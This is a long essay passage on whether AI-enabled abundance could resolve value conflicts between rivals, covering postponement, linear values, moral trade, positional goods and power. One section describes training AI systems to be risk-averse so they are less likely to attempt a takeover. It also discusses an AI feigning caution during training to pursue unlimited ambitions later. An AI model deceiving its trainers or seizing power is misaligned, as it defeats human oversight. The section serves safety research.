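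Some decisions about values can't wait for any of these arrangements, because developers have to give AI systems some character before using them. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that today's choices could set precedents for much more capable systems. MacAskill raised the possibility of giving an AI the deliberately broad goal of a world where power is widely distributed, AI is not in charge and people are able to reflect. Rivals who disagree about everything else might accept such an AI as a caretaker. MacAskill also worries about AI systems that reinforce their users' political and ethical views. Rivals who each relied on such a system for advice during the waiting period would not learn much.

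### Whether more reflection would bring the rivals closer

Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, think that two sides who postpone a value conflict could easily move further apart over time, rather than come to agree as some supporters of postponement might hope. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people have done very little moral reflection so far, which may explain much of today's agreement. In future, people could also alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with very different personalities, which would give their views many more ways to diverge.

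Even people who converge on the same moral theory could disagree about how to apply it. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences that nobody has had yet. If there are no objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for two people to settle on the same answers. If such facts exist, the truth may look so alien that people would rather not learn it, or would learn it and not act on it.

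This weakens the hope of agreement much more than it weakens the case for waiting. In the example with A and B, each side gained 30 by correcting its own mistakes. As long as each decides for its own half, both keep that gain even if their plans become more different.

Some questions can't be divided between rivals, though, such as what rights all digital minds should have, or what anyone may do to the Earth. If the rivals expect to disagree more over time, they should agree on rules for these questions early, while they still have some common ground. Christiano gives another reason to do so early. Before the rivals know who will be more powerful, both can see the point of promising to treat each other with respect, but once one of them is clearly ahead, it may no longer want to make that promise.

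Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that most people would act on what they learned. They imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Very few people would cancel the present. If rivals treat their deepest values the same way, the option to change course is worth much less than 30.

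Postponing value conflicts would be worth something even if nobody's ultimate values changed, because people also make factual mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A government could drop its favourite policy after learning that it makes people miserable.

A party that is certain of its doctrine puts 100 percent where A put 70, so it expects to gain nothing by learning. It may still gain from what the other side learns. Suppose a church believes that honest study gives its secular rival a 20 percent chance of adopting the church's doctrine, after which the rival's half would also serve the church's plan. Waiting is then worth about 2 points to the church on the same scale as before if values are logarithmic, and 20 if they are linear. Either figure is far more than the church would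 lose in a century to the expansion of the universe.

The church may worry more about its own members changing their minds. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced that he had received a revelation against plural marriage, a defining practice of the faith. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An outsider could see this as evidence that certainty doesn't last and that even people who are certain should keep their options open, while a believer in the old doctrine could see it as evidence that delay corrupts the faithful. An agreement could let a group with this worry commit its own share immediately while everyone else keeps theirs open, but the group's descendants would then have to live with a decision they might reject.

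Others will refuse to wait because they think a grave wrong is happening now. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Chickens seem to feel pain and fear, and at that rate, fifty years of careful reflection could mean more than 3.5 trillion further deaths.

Rivals can postpone permanent decisions without freezing today's laws, so opponents of the slaughter could keep campaigning against it or demand limits on it as a condition of signing. They might also accept some delay for the sake of the animals. Suppose they could force through a ban that ended the slaughter today, but waiting fifty years and persuading people would raise the chance of ending it for good by one percentage point. Waiting would spare more animals on average if a failed ban meant more than 5,000 years of slaughter at today's rate. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks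 we have a duty to stop a present wrong regardless of the totals.

The US Constitution shows how such a delay can harm people who had no part in the bargain. The framers disagreed about the slave trade, and in 1787 they barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The delay helped the states form a union, but it also let ships legally bring in enslaved people for two more decades. Congress banned the imports from the first day of 1808, but slavery itself continued until 1865. Rivals who postpone a conflict over chickens or digital minds could likewise both benefit while a third group is harmed. To answer that objection, they would have to protect the third group during the wait, which may mean settling part of the conflict first.

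## What if some values always want more resources?

A party with linear values loses almost nothing by waiting but a great deal by sharing. Half of the total is only half as good as the whole, however large the total grows, so the party's break-even probability never rises above five-ninths.

The best-known linear view is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Each individual still has diminishing returns, since a tenth car makes hardly anyone happier. But a total utilitarian can spend the price of that car on bringing another happy person into existence. Two galaxies can support twice as many happy lives as one, so on this view the outcome is twice as good.

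Linear values can also be selfish or religious. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or ever more shrines to their own image. A believer who wants as many worshippers as possible for the true god could need very little personally and still want the resources of every star.

### Why linear values may become more common

Few people today act as if they could use a galaxy. But most people want several things at once, and they satisfy the easy wants first. A formula from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, illustrates the effect. It describes someone who spends money on basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, and on simulated copies of themselves:

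value = √(dollars spent on basics) + 0.025 × (dollars spent on copies)

This person spends the first $400 on basics, where it does more good. Beyond that, another dollar of basics adds less than the 0.025 that a dollar of copies adds, so all further money goes to copies. The share spent on copies is 20 percent with $500, 96 percent with $10,000, and 99.96 percent with $1 million. An economist who studied this person at $300 would find diminishing returns and no sign of the linear want for copies. Published estimates of risk aversion could miss such wants in the same way.

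Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may be more likely to adopt linear views. For instance, someone who values happy lives might find no reason why the billionth life should count for less than the first just because the others exist.

Even if few people reach such views, those few may come to own most of the resources. People who care about the distant future as much as the present save more, so their wealth grows faster. People with linear values are also willing to swap a safe holding near Earth for a larger claim on distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor expect people whose wants level off to avoid such gambles and trade most of their resources to people with linear values.

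The behaviour of rich people gives some reason for doubt. Billionaires have already satisfied their easy wants, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a real return of 5 percent. This is evidence against a shift towards altruism, though it doesn't rule out selfish linear wants. Bain and Bongiorno's surveys are more direct evidence against linear wants, because most people in them wanted only a limited fortune. Anybody who says today that they would want a millionth shrine as much as the first is guessing. Patient savers also need time to accumulate their wealth, and they won't have that time if the big decisions come early.

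If people's wants are satisfied in this order, rivals should settle their shares early, even while they leave their values open. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once very rich, the same people would bargain over the linear wants that remain. A ruler who foresees this could already bargain on behalf of those later wants, but few rulers seem to plan for what they would want at that level of wealth.

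### Trading with someone who always wants more

Parties with linear values can still gain from trade if the other side wants something different. Suppose most people want a comfortable, recognisably human future, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. On Ord's estimate of the number of reachable galaxies, the utilitarians give up one galaxy in about 20 billion, and the majority still has more room than it needs. An equal division would have taken away half of what the utilitarians care about and given the majority ten billion galaxies it had little use for. After the trade, neither group could gain much by fighting, provided the majority doesn't mind what happens in the other galaxies.

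Two groups can make a similar trade even if both have linear values, as long as they care about different materials or places. One might need rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while the other wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. They could also trade if one wants its resources sooner than the other.

Before Drexler's talk, Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values that compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. According to *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, a related essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compromise can give each side more of what it wants than its share of power would suggest.

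*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) develops a theory of moral trade, which it defines as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and both think the world is better for it.

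Another of Ord's examples is closer to a contest between states. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. Even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, they should accept the deal as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Two governments that arm against each other are often in the same position, because much of what one spends only offsets what the other spends.

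Ord also notes that very little moral trade takes place and that almost no institutions exist to arrange it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help by finding possible bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

### Building something that both sides value

Trade is harder if two parties with linear values want the same matter and energy for different purposes. They may still be able to build something that serves both views. If one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

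Two such parties can at most about double their value by using all the resources for a shared design instead of splitting them. With an equal split, each can fill its half with its ideal society and get 50 percent of the value it would get from filling everything. A shared design can't give either party more than 100 percent. If the shared design achieves 80 percent of each side's ideal, both get 1.6 times as much value as from a split. If it achieves only 40 percent, they do better to split the resources.

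Even a gain of this size could change whether a party decides to fight. If a failed attempt to seize everything leaves the loser with nothing, a party with linear values should reject a plain division when its chance of winning is above 50 percent, but it should accept the 80 percent design unless its chance is above 80 percent. However, such a design may not exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these compromises are unlikely if the best use of resources is very specific under each view. For example, the mind that produces the most bliss from a given amount of energy might have no capacity for wisdom.

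Parties with nearly identical views may gain the least from a deal. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia might agree on a temple in a protected forest, but Annie and Bob can't design a service that worships both gods, because each thinks the other's god is wrong. Two branches of a religion, or two factions of a revolutionary party, could therefore find it harder to make a deal than two groups with almost nothing in common.

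### Goods that many people value a little

Larger gains are possible with many parties. A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons but no one values enough to pay for alone, such as relieving poverty in distant countries. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor take the name from Christiano and trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

In their main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Everyone's values are linear, and each person thinks a galaxy of their own copies is a thousand times as good as a galaxy of civilisations. If they act separately, everyone makes copies and gets a value of 1 from their own galaxy. If they all agree to build civilisations, each person gets a thousandth as much value from each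 of the million galaxies, for a total of 1,000.

The agreement is worthwhile if the number of people, multiplied by the relative value of the shared good, exceeds 1. Two rulers with equal shares would therefore each have to value the shared good more than half as much as their private projects. Even in a very large group, someone could still be tempted to seize everything. Taking all million galaxies and filling them with copies would yield a value of 1,000,000, so if failure left them with nothing, the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a thousand. That is still much better than having no agreement, when a chance above one in a million would be enough.

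In a second example, which includes ordinary needs, the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, whose values follow the formula for basics and copies. They also care very slightly about shared civilisations, valuing each dollar spent on them one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on copies.

| Who controls the money | Spent on basics | Spent on copies | Spent on shared civilisations |
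|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared civilisations, and that person values this $10 billion twice as much as $1 spent on copies. People even cut their spending on basics from $400 to $100. Under the formula, each person scores 260 when they act separately and 505 when they act together. With fewer than 5 billion people, the civilisations would get nothing.

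But a person who drops out while everyone else pays does better still. They keep their whole $10,000, lose almost none of the shared good, and score 755. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays and they all return to 260. Economists call this free-riding, and governments deal with it through compulsory taxes.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor came to doubt their initial hope that advanced AI would make taxes unnecessary, since it could make voluntary contracts easy to negotiate and enforce. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, each person has a good reason to sign, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it needs only 90 percent, each person can hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. In their model of the 90 percent rule, when 1,000 people can each pay $1 towards something worth $9 to each of them, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With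 100 million people and a benefit of $900 each, it can succeed as rarely as one time in 100,000. Paying people a small bonus if the contract fails doesn't help much, because the temptation to hold out comes from the chance that it will succeed.

If people expect a contract and have the technology to change their own values, they might even stop caring about the shared good so that nobody asks them to contribute. The organiser could promise that the contract will include everyone who had ever cared about it, but then organisers and free-riders would race to commit themselves first. This is a problem for rivals who want to postpone decisions about values, because a long wait would give people time to make such changes.

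The essay also considers a form of cooperation that needs no contract. Suppose the universe, or a collection of universes, contains huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways. One agent's choice to fund the shared good is then evidence that the others will too. An agent who counts this as a reason to act has no incentive to free-ride, because it would then expect the others to free-ride as well. Few governments are likely to base a treaty on this idea.

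For these reasons, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor currently favour governments that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods. No such government has authority over both the United States and China. Each could tax its own citizens, but a common fund would require them to trust each other, and it might not appeal to their citizens anyway. Someone who values their own nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the world's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people everywhere. Moral public goods could then unite people within each country without reducing the conflict between the two.

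The result also fails for some kinds of values. People today tend to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, and rarely change it when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If this reflects their values, making shared goods cheaper won't persuade them to spend more.

Spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose each person wants one unit of private goods before anything else, and none after that. With 100 units of wealth, a single ruler would keep one and spend 99 on the shared good, while ten people would keep one each and spend 90, even if they cooperated. When returns diminish more gradually, as with square-root utility, many people spend more on shared goods than a single ruler would if they cooperate, and less if they act separately. Cooperation never reduced spending on shared goods in the cases that Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor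 checked, but they are unsure which of these cases future people will resemble.

### Training AI systems to want less

Developers may be able to train AI systems to be satisfied with less, which nobody can do with a rival government. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought's Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training with this aim. A system trained this way would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A payment of about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, could secure its cooperation.

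The proposal is a safeguard in case an AI ends up with an unintended goal, such as making paperclips. If each dollar always buys the same number of paperclips, an AI that values each additional paperclip equally will also value each additional dollar equally. Training it to be cautious with money must therefore change what it wants, make it misjudge what money can buy, or make it irrational. Thornley and MacAskill think the training would most likely change what it wants, because mistakes and irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training. The AI might still want paperclips, but value each additional one less.

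Developers wouldn't need to get an AI's degree of risk aversion exactly right. An AI with a coefficient of risk aversion 10,000 times smaller would require about $3.94 million, which could still be a reasonable price for superhuman work. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an AI might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

The arrangement works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover. A guaranteed $800 would bring the recommended type of AI so close to its maximum value that it would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99.97 percent confident of success. A sufficiently powerful system might be that confident. In an online discussion of the Forethought proposal, critics objected that caution might just delay takeover attempts until they were more likely to work. Thornley replied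 that people could use the time to pay cautious systems to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

An intelligent system might also give up its caution after reasoning about it. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it seems unwise to prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. But they argue that the preference is consistent, so nobody could exploit it with a series of bets that guaranteed the AI a loss. Some cautious people would refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred, because they expect the wins and losses to average out. But an AI with the recommended values that rejects one such bet would also reject any number of independent ones.

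It is less clear that caution learned from small gambles would carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, which developers can't safely offer during training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested a limited version of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained a small language model on prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option 2.45 percent of the time before training, and about 46, 65 and 67 percent of the time after training with three different methods. The caution carried over to much larger prizes, but a system that still fails to choose the safe option about a third of the time would be dangerous if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

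Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. On the main tests, the two Gemma models became almost as cautious as they were when given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. All four also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which was unintended. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to get the models to cooperate by paying them.

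Even good results on such tests could be misleading. An AI that already has unlimited ambitions might pretend to be cautious during training so it can pursue them later. Thornley and MacAskill hope that AI systems will learn caution before they can carry out this deception, since caution seems simple and quick to learn. In another discussion, one of the Forethought authors was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent systems reliably cautious in situations very different from their training.

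## What about status, power and other goods that cannot be multiplied?

A believer who wants temples on every planet can at least get more temples as resources grow. But a government that wants to be the richest in the world gets no closer to that goal if every other government's wealth grows at the same rate as its own, because only one can be the richest.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise between four- and eightfold in a century. He thought absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, might soon be satisfied. But he thought relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them puts us above other people, might be insatiable, because a higher general standard also raises the level we have to beat.

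In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" but never defined it exactly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes Hirsch to mean scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes, status symbols and leadership jobs. The economist Robert Frank later used the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with what other people have, and most economists now follow him. A stretch of coast is positional in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make much more of it, but a swimmer can enjoy it without comparing it with anything. To avoid confusion, Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider class "fixed supply goods".

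Hirsch's argument is almost the opposite of Drexler's. Once growth has given most people food, clothing and shelter, they turn to things that growth can't supply. They bid up the price of the best land, or study for longer to get the same jobs, and the old quarrels over who gets what return. Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

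The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), calls this direction "needlessly gloomy". Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected to the claim that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. That claim is surely too strong, since a vaccine protects a child no matter how many other children have it. But Drexler's argument would be in doubt if even one powerful rival cared more about its rank, a unique thing such as a holy site, or ruling other people than about getting richer.

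### How a wish to be ahead changes the arithmetic

Suppose A cares both about how much its holdings grow and about how they compare with B's. Let w be the weight on comparison, from 0 to 1. A's utility is then

(1 − w) × ln(A's growth in holdings) + w × ln(A's holdings ÷ B's holdings)

A and B again start with 0.5 each, and the total grows a thousandfold. An equal split multiplies A's holdings by 1,000 and leaves A level with B, which is worth 6.91 × (1 − w). If A takes 90 percent, its holdings grow 1,800-fold and it becomes nine times as rich as B, which is worth 7.50 × (1 − w) + 2.20 × w. If a failed attempt returns both sides to the start, it is worth 0, so the break-even probability is

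p = 6.91(1 − w) ÷ [7.50(1 − w) + 2.20w]

The table gives the results, with two other cases for comparison.

| Weight on relative position (w) | Total grows by 50%, failure wrecks the growth | Total grows 1,000-fold, failure wrecks the growth | Any growth, failure destroys nothing and the loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| 1/3 | 19% | 80% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 71% | 58% |
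| 0.9 | 2% | 25% | 51% |

A moderate concern with rank weakens the argument without defeating it. Two evenly matched rivals who put half their weight on comparison should still share the thousandfold total, though they would fight over the smaller total. If the weight on comparison, w, is above about 0.74, they should fight over the larger total too.

A rival that cares mostly about rank is also hard to deter with the threat of ruin. At a weight of 0.9 on rank, A needs only a 25 percent chance of winning if failure would wreck the expansion for both sides, but a 51 percent chance if failure would leave B rich and A behind, because shared ruin keeps A level with B. With a weight above about 0.71, A would rather both sides stay as they are today than become 200 times richer itself while B becomes nine times as rich as A. That future therefore isn't a Pareto improvement by A's standards, even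 though both sides would have far more.

The formula assumes that A wants as large a lead as possible, but some people only want to be first. *Priority and Position*, by the philosopher Christopher Freiman, recalls that the soprano Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than an opera company's next best-paid singer. Many Americans may also want only a small lead. The University of Vermont summarised research by its economist Sara Solnick as "just ahead of the Joneses". If A were like Callas, A could leave B with 49.9 percent, and B would lose almost nothing materially by agreeing. No division could satisfy both rivals if each were like Callas.

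### How much people care about relative position

In the best-known survey on the subject, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other, they earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

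We can use this choice to estimate w. Moving to the first world halves your income but divides everyone else's by eight, which under the formula is worthwhile only if w is at least one-third. If half the respondents chose it, the typical weight was about a third, which gives a break-even probability of 80 percent for the thousandfold expansion.

The answers varied with the good. In *Mea Culpa*, a post about this research, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the 1998 finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a 2005 survey, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were also among the least positional. This helps Drexler's argument, since better medicine is one of the main things rivals would gain from AI. But respondents in the same survey made positional choices more often for public goods, which governments mainly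 provide, than for private ones.

Researchers found similar concerns in other countries. Francisco Alpízar and colleagues surveyed students in Costa Rica for *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* and found that relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, while absolute amounts mattered even for cars and houses. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, found that Swedes cared a lot about their relative position in income and cars, but little about it in leisure and car safety. Ronald Wendner and Lawrence Goulder reviewed the evidence in 2008 and suggested a weight on relative position between 0.2 and 0.4, which would put the break-even probability between 77 and 86 percent.

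Results from poor countries are more mixed. Alpaslan Akay and colleagues reported in 2012 that poor farmers in northern Ethiopia cared little about relative position. If people start to care about rank once they have enough to live on, as Hirsch thought, abundance could raise w along with everyone's wealth. If w rose from one-third to two-thirds, the break-even probability would fall from 80 to 58 percent.

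Some evidence also comes from behaviour. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes who earned less than average performed worse as the gap widened. They may have wanted a higher rank or felt that their pay was unfair. A fair division could satisfy somebody who resents unfairness, but not somebody who wants to be on top.

The dispute over income and happiness is partly about w. Under the formula, doubling everyone's income does (1 − w) times as much for you as doubling yours alone. If w were 1, rich people would be happier than their poorer neighbours, but growth would not raise average happiness. Richard Easterlin reported roughly this pattern in the United States in 1974. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness does rise with national income, about as steeply as it does between richer and poorer people within a country, which would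 put w close to 0. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that such critics had mistaken short-term ups and downs for a long-term trend.

That disagreement remains open. Even if Easterlin is right about the trend, the reason may be that people get used to what they have, whether or not they compare themselves with anyone. In 2023, Daniel Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers settled a narrower question by finding that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans, well beyond $100,000. But their research compares people within one country, so it can't separate the pleasure of having money from the pleasure of having more than others.

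All of these studies are about individuals. A government's choice depends on its leaders, who have spent their careers competing for rank and may care about it much more than the average person. It also depends on citizens, who would bear the burden of a conflict. The respondents compared themselves with unspecified "others", while the United States and China each compare themselves with one particular rival. Even if a leader said that being ahead mattered, it would be hard to tell from a survey whether the reason was pride or fear of attack. A weight of one-third is a reasonable guess for a person choosing a salary, but nobody has measured the weight for a state, let alone a religious or political movement.

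### Can everyone keep their rank?

Drexler answers the worry about status by pointing out that the rich can stay ahead while everyone's living standards rise. In his talk, the billionaires remain on top and build starships, while the poorest people "only have orbital spacecraft". If everyone's holdings grow by the same factor, their relative wealth stays the same, so anyone who doesn't care solely about relative position gains.

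This solution suits whoever is already ahead. Suppose A starts with 80 percent of the resources and B with 20 percent, both have a weight of 0.5, and a failed grab by either would return them to the start. If they keep those shares of the thousandfold total, A would need an 88 percent chance of success to break even on a grab for 90 percent, and B would need a 58 percent chance. With an equal split, A would need 64 percent and B 77 percent. A country that expects to overtake its rival in the next few decades could find it humiliating to keep the current shares, while the present leader could feel the same about an equal split.

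Rivals can do better if one cares much less about rank than the other. Suppose both begin with half, A doesn't care about rank, and B gives it a weight of 0.9. With an equal split of the thousandfold total, B would gamble on a 25 percent chance of winning. If A lets B have 80 percent of the total, B would need a 73 percent chance to gamble, and A, now 400 times richer than before, would still need an 80 percent chance. If the total had grown by only 50 percent, the same deal wouldn't work, because A's fifth would be less than it started with. Abundance therefore makes it possible to buy off a status-seeker, at least if the other side doesn't also seek status. It also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate how much they care about rank.

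People can also compete in different hierarchies. At the 2008 Olympics, China won the most gold medals and the United States the most medals overall. Chinese media generally ranked countries by golds and American media by total medals, so both publics could read that their country had come first. In an abundant world, people could invent many more contests. Bostrom gives the example of golf, in which players adopt an arbitrary goal and agree to pursue it with an inconvenient tool, in *The path to utopia*, a 2024 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg.

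Whether this works depends on whom people compare themselves with. *Money and Success* found that people care more about how they compare with their friends than with their parents, and least about how they compare with their siblings. Among the athletes, relative pay had a stronger effect on players who were more integrated. Two communities that have little to do with each other may therefore be content with separate hierarchies, but two great powers that watch each other constantly are more likely to care about the same one.

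Bostrom also told Greenberg about two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to upgrade, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. But they could agree to halve the length of both yachts, which would save a lot of money without changing whose is bigger. Tyssedal notes that Hirsch considered this kind of competition wasteful compared with what people could achieve by coordinating. Rivals for status can likewise limit what they spend on competing and keep the competition away from weapons.

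A more radical solution would be to change what people want. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world" in which human labour is obsolete and human nature is fully malleable. If two rivals with a weight of 0.9 could both stop caring about rank, their break-even probability would rise from 25 to 92 percent. But the technology for this won't exist yet when they have to decide whether to fight, and a proud nation may regard losing its pride as a defeat.

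Hanson complains in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom's book says little about honour or the enjoyment of conquest and mostly considers the wishes of people like Bostrom. This is a serious gap when the aim is to prevent a war, since the people most likely to start one may want quite different things.

Bostrom is more hopeful about the transition itself. He suggested to Big Think that people generally find it easier to be generous when they are doing well and have had a big windfall. The economist John Nye, quoted by Econlib (2011), thinks that rapid growth can mask the struggle over status goods, but that the conflicts become "really vicious" when growth stops. If both are right, the years of fastest growth would be the best time to agree on rules for the slower years that follow.

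### Things there is only one of

Making both sides richer can't settle who gets a unique thing. If two rivals bid for the same painting and both become a thousand times wealthier, both can bid a thousand times as much, and the same side wins at a much higher price.

Abundance can still make a unique thing less worth fighting for. Suppose B holds a holy site that A values as much as a hundredfold increase in its own wealth, and the two have agreed to split everything else equally. If A seizes the site, it also keeps its half of the wealth, but if it tries and fails, neither side's wealth grows. A should try if its chance of success is above 8 percent when total wealth would otherwise grow by 50 percent, but only if it is above 60 percent when total wealth would grow a thousandfold. This assumes that A is willing to weigh the site against wealth, which people often refuse to do with things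 they hold sacred.

Rivals can sometimes share a unique thing without deciding whose it is. Six Christian churches use the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem under rules that an Ottoman decree confirmed in 1852. The rules cover who may use which parts of the building and when, but leave the deeper claims unsettled. They have survived several wars and changes of government, although Greek and Armenian monks fought there in 2008.

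Being first is harder to share, because each first happens only once. Two countries could land on Mars together, but neither would have beaten the other. An expanding civilisation would create new firsts, such as the first landing on each moon of Jupiter, as well as new landscapes and works of art. These help only if people accept them as substitutes. A pilgrim won't accept a replica of Jerusalem, although someone who wants a quiet beach may be happy with a new one.

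Ordinary land could also become scarce again. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom underplays the limits set by positional goods and by the wills of other people. Once an AI system can copy itself and pass on its traits, the lineages that reproduce fastest will spread until they run into limits, most obviously near their place of origin. A population that doubled every year would use up a thousandfold increase in resources in ten years. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume hostile competition, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But a division of resources that didn't account for reproduction might leave everyone short of space again quite soon, so rivals may need to agree on limits to copying as well.

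### Power over other people

Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". In the talk, Drexler says that preserving everyone's relative status while also reducing oppression is "more challenging", and that we object to other people's wealth and security because those people tend to use them at our expense. Drexler hopes AI will make strong defences possible. These would remove much of the reason to seek power for safety, and would protect people from those who simply want to rule.

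But defences wouldn't satisfy people who want to rule others, and abundance may take away the power they already have. In 1958, the economist Roy Harrod used the term "oligarchic wealth" for satisfactions that a minority can enjoy but the majority never could, including mansions that require many servants. If everyone were a thousand times richer, few people would need to work as servants. Robots could do the housework, but an employer who enjoyed being obeyed would miss the servants. A dictator who controls people through food rations or government jobs would lose much of that control once those people could get everything they needed elsewhere.

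Such a dictator could be among the few people who are worse off in Drexler's paretotopia, but may also be the person who has to sign the agreement. Suppose A values ruling B as much as the whole thousandfold expansion, and otherwise has logarithmic values with no concern for rank. If a failed attempt to take over B would wreck the expansion, the value A places on ruling B lowers its break-even chance of success from 92 to 48 percent.

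Some people who enjoy command could get it from games, from organisations people join freely, or from machines. Someone who wants unwilling people to submit can't have that without making those people worse off, so no Pareto improvement can include it. B also has more reason to resist, since it would lose its freedom as well as its share. Defences that cut the chance of a successful takeover from 60 percent to 30 percent would keep the peace with such a rival, but an equal share of a thousandfold expansion would not.

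## What about values that concern how other people live?

Some people don't want to rule their neighbours but can't accept what their neighbours do. A believer may want blasphemy to end everywhere, not only at home. An opponent of animal farming objects to farms in every country, and someone who thinks simulated minds can suffer will want no such suffering on anyone's computers. Giving these people more resources doesn't remove what they object to, and giving their rivals more may produce much more of it.

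Growth has already had this effect on farming. Forethought notes that factory farms did not exist in 1900. By 2025, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in them.

### When a richer rival is worse

Suppose A has logarithmic values and objects to something B does in its own territory. A would give up 5 percent of its present wealth to end the practice, and considers twice as much of it twice as bad. If A wins 90 percent of the total, it can end the practice. If A tries to win that share and fails, the expansion is lost and everything stays as it is today. The table gives the probability of winning at which A breaks even.

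| How the practice grows | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at today's level | 39% | 92% |
| With the square root of B's wealth | 38% | 71% |
| In proportion to B's wealth | 36% | A should fight at any odds |

In the bottom row, an equal split of the thousandfold total makes A a thousand times richer, which adds 6.91 on the logarithmic scale. But it also multiplies the practice by a thousand, which A counts as a loss of about 51. A would therefore rather that neither side got richer, and even a grab that is certain to fail is worthwhile for A because it wrecks the expansion. A would prefer the equal split to today's world only if it objected so mildly that it would now pay less than 0.7 percent of its wealth to end the practice.

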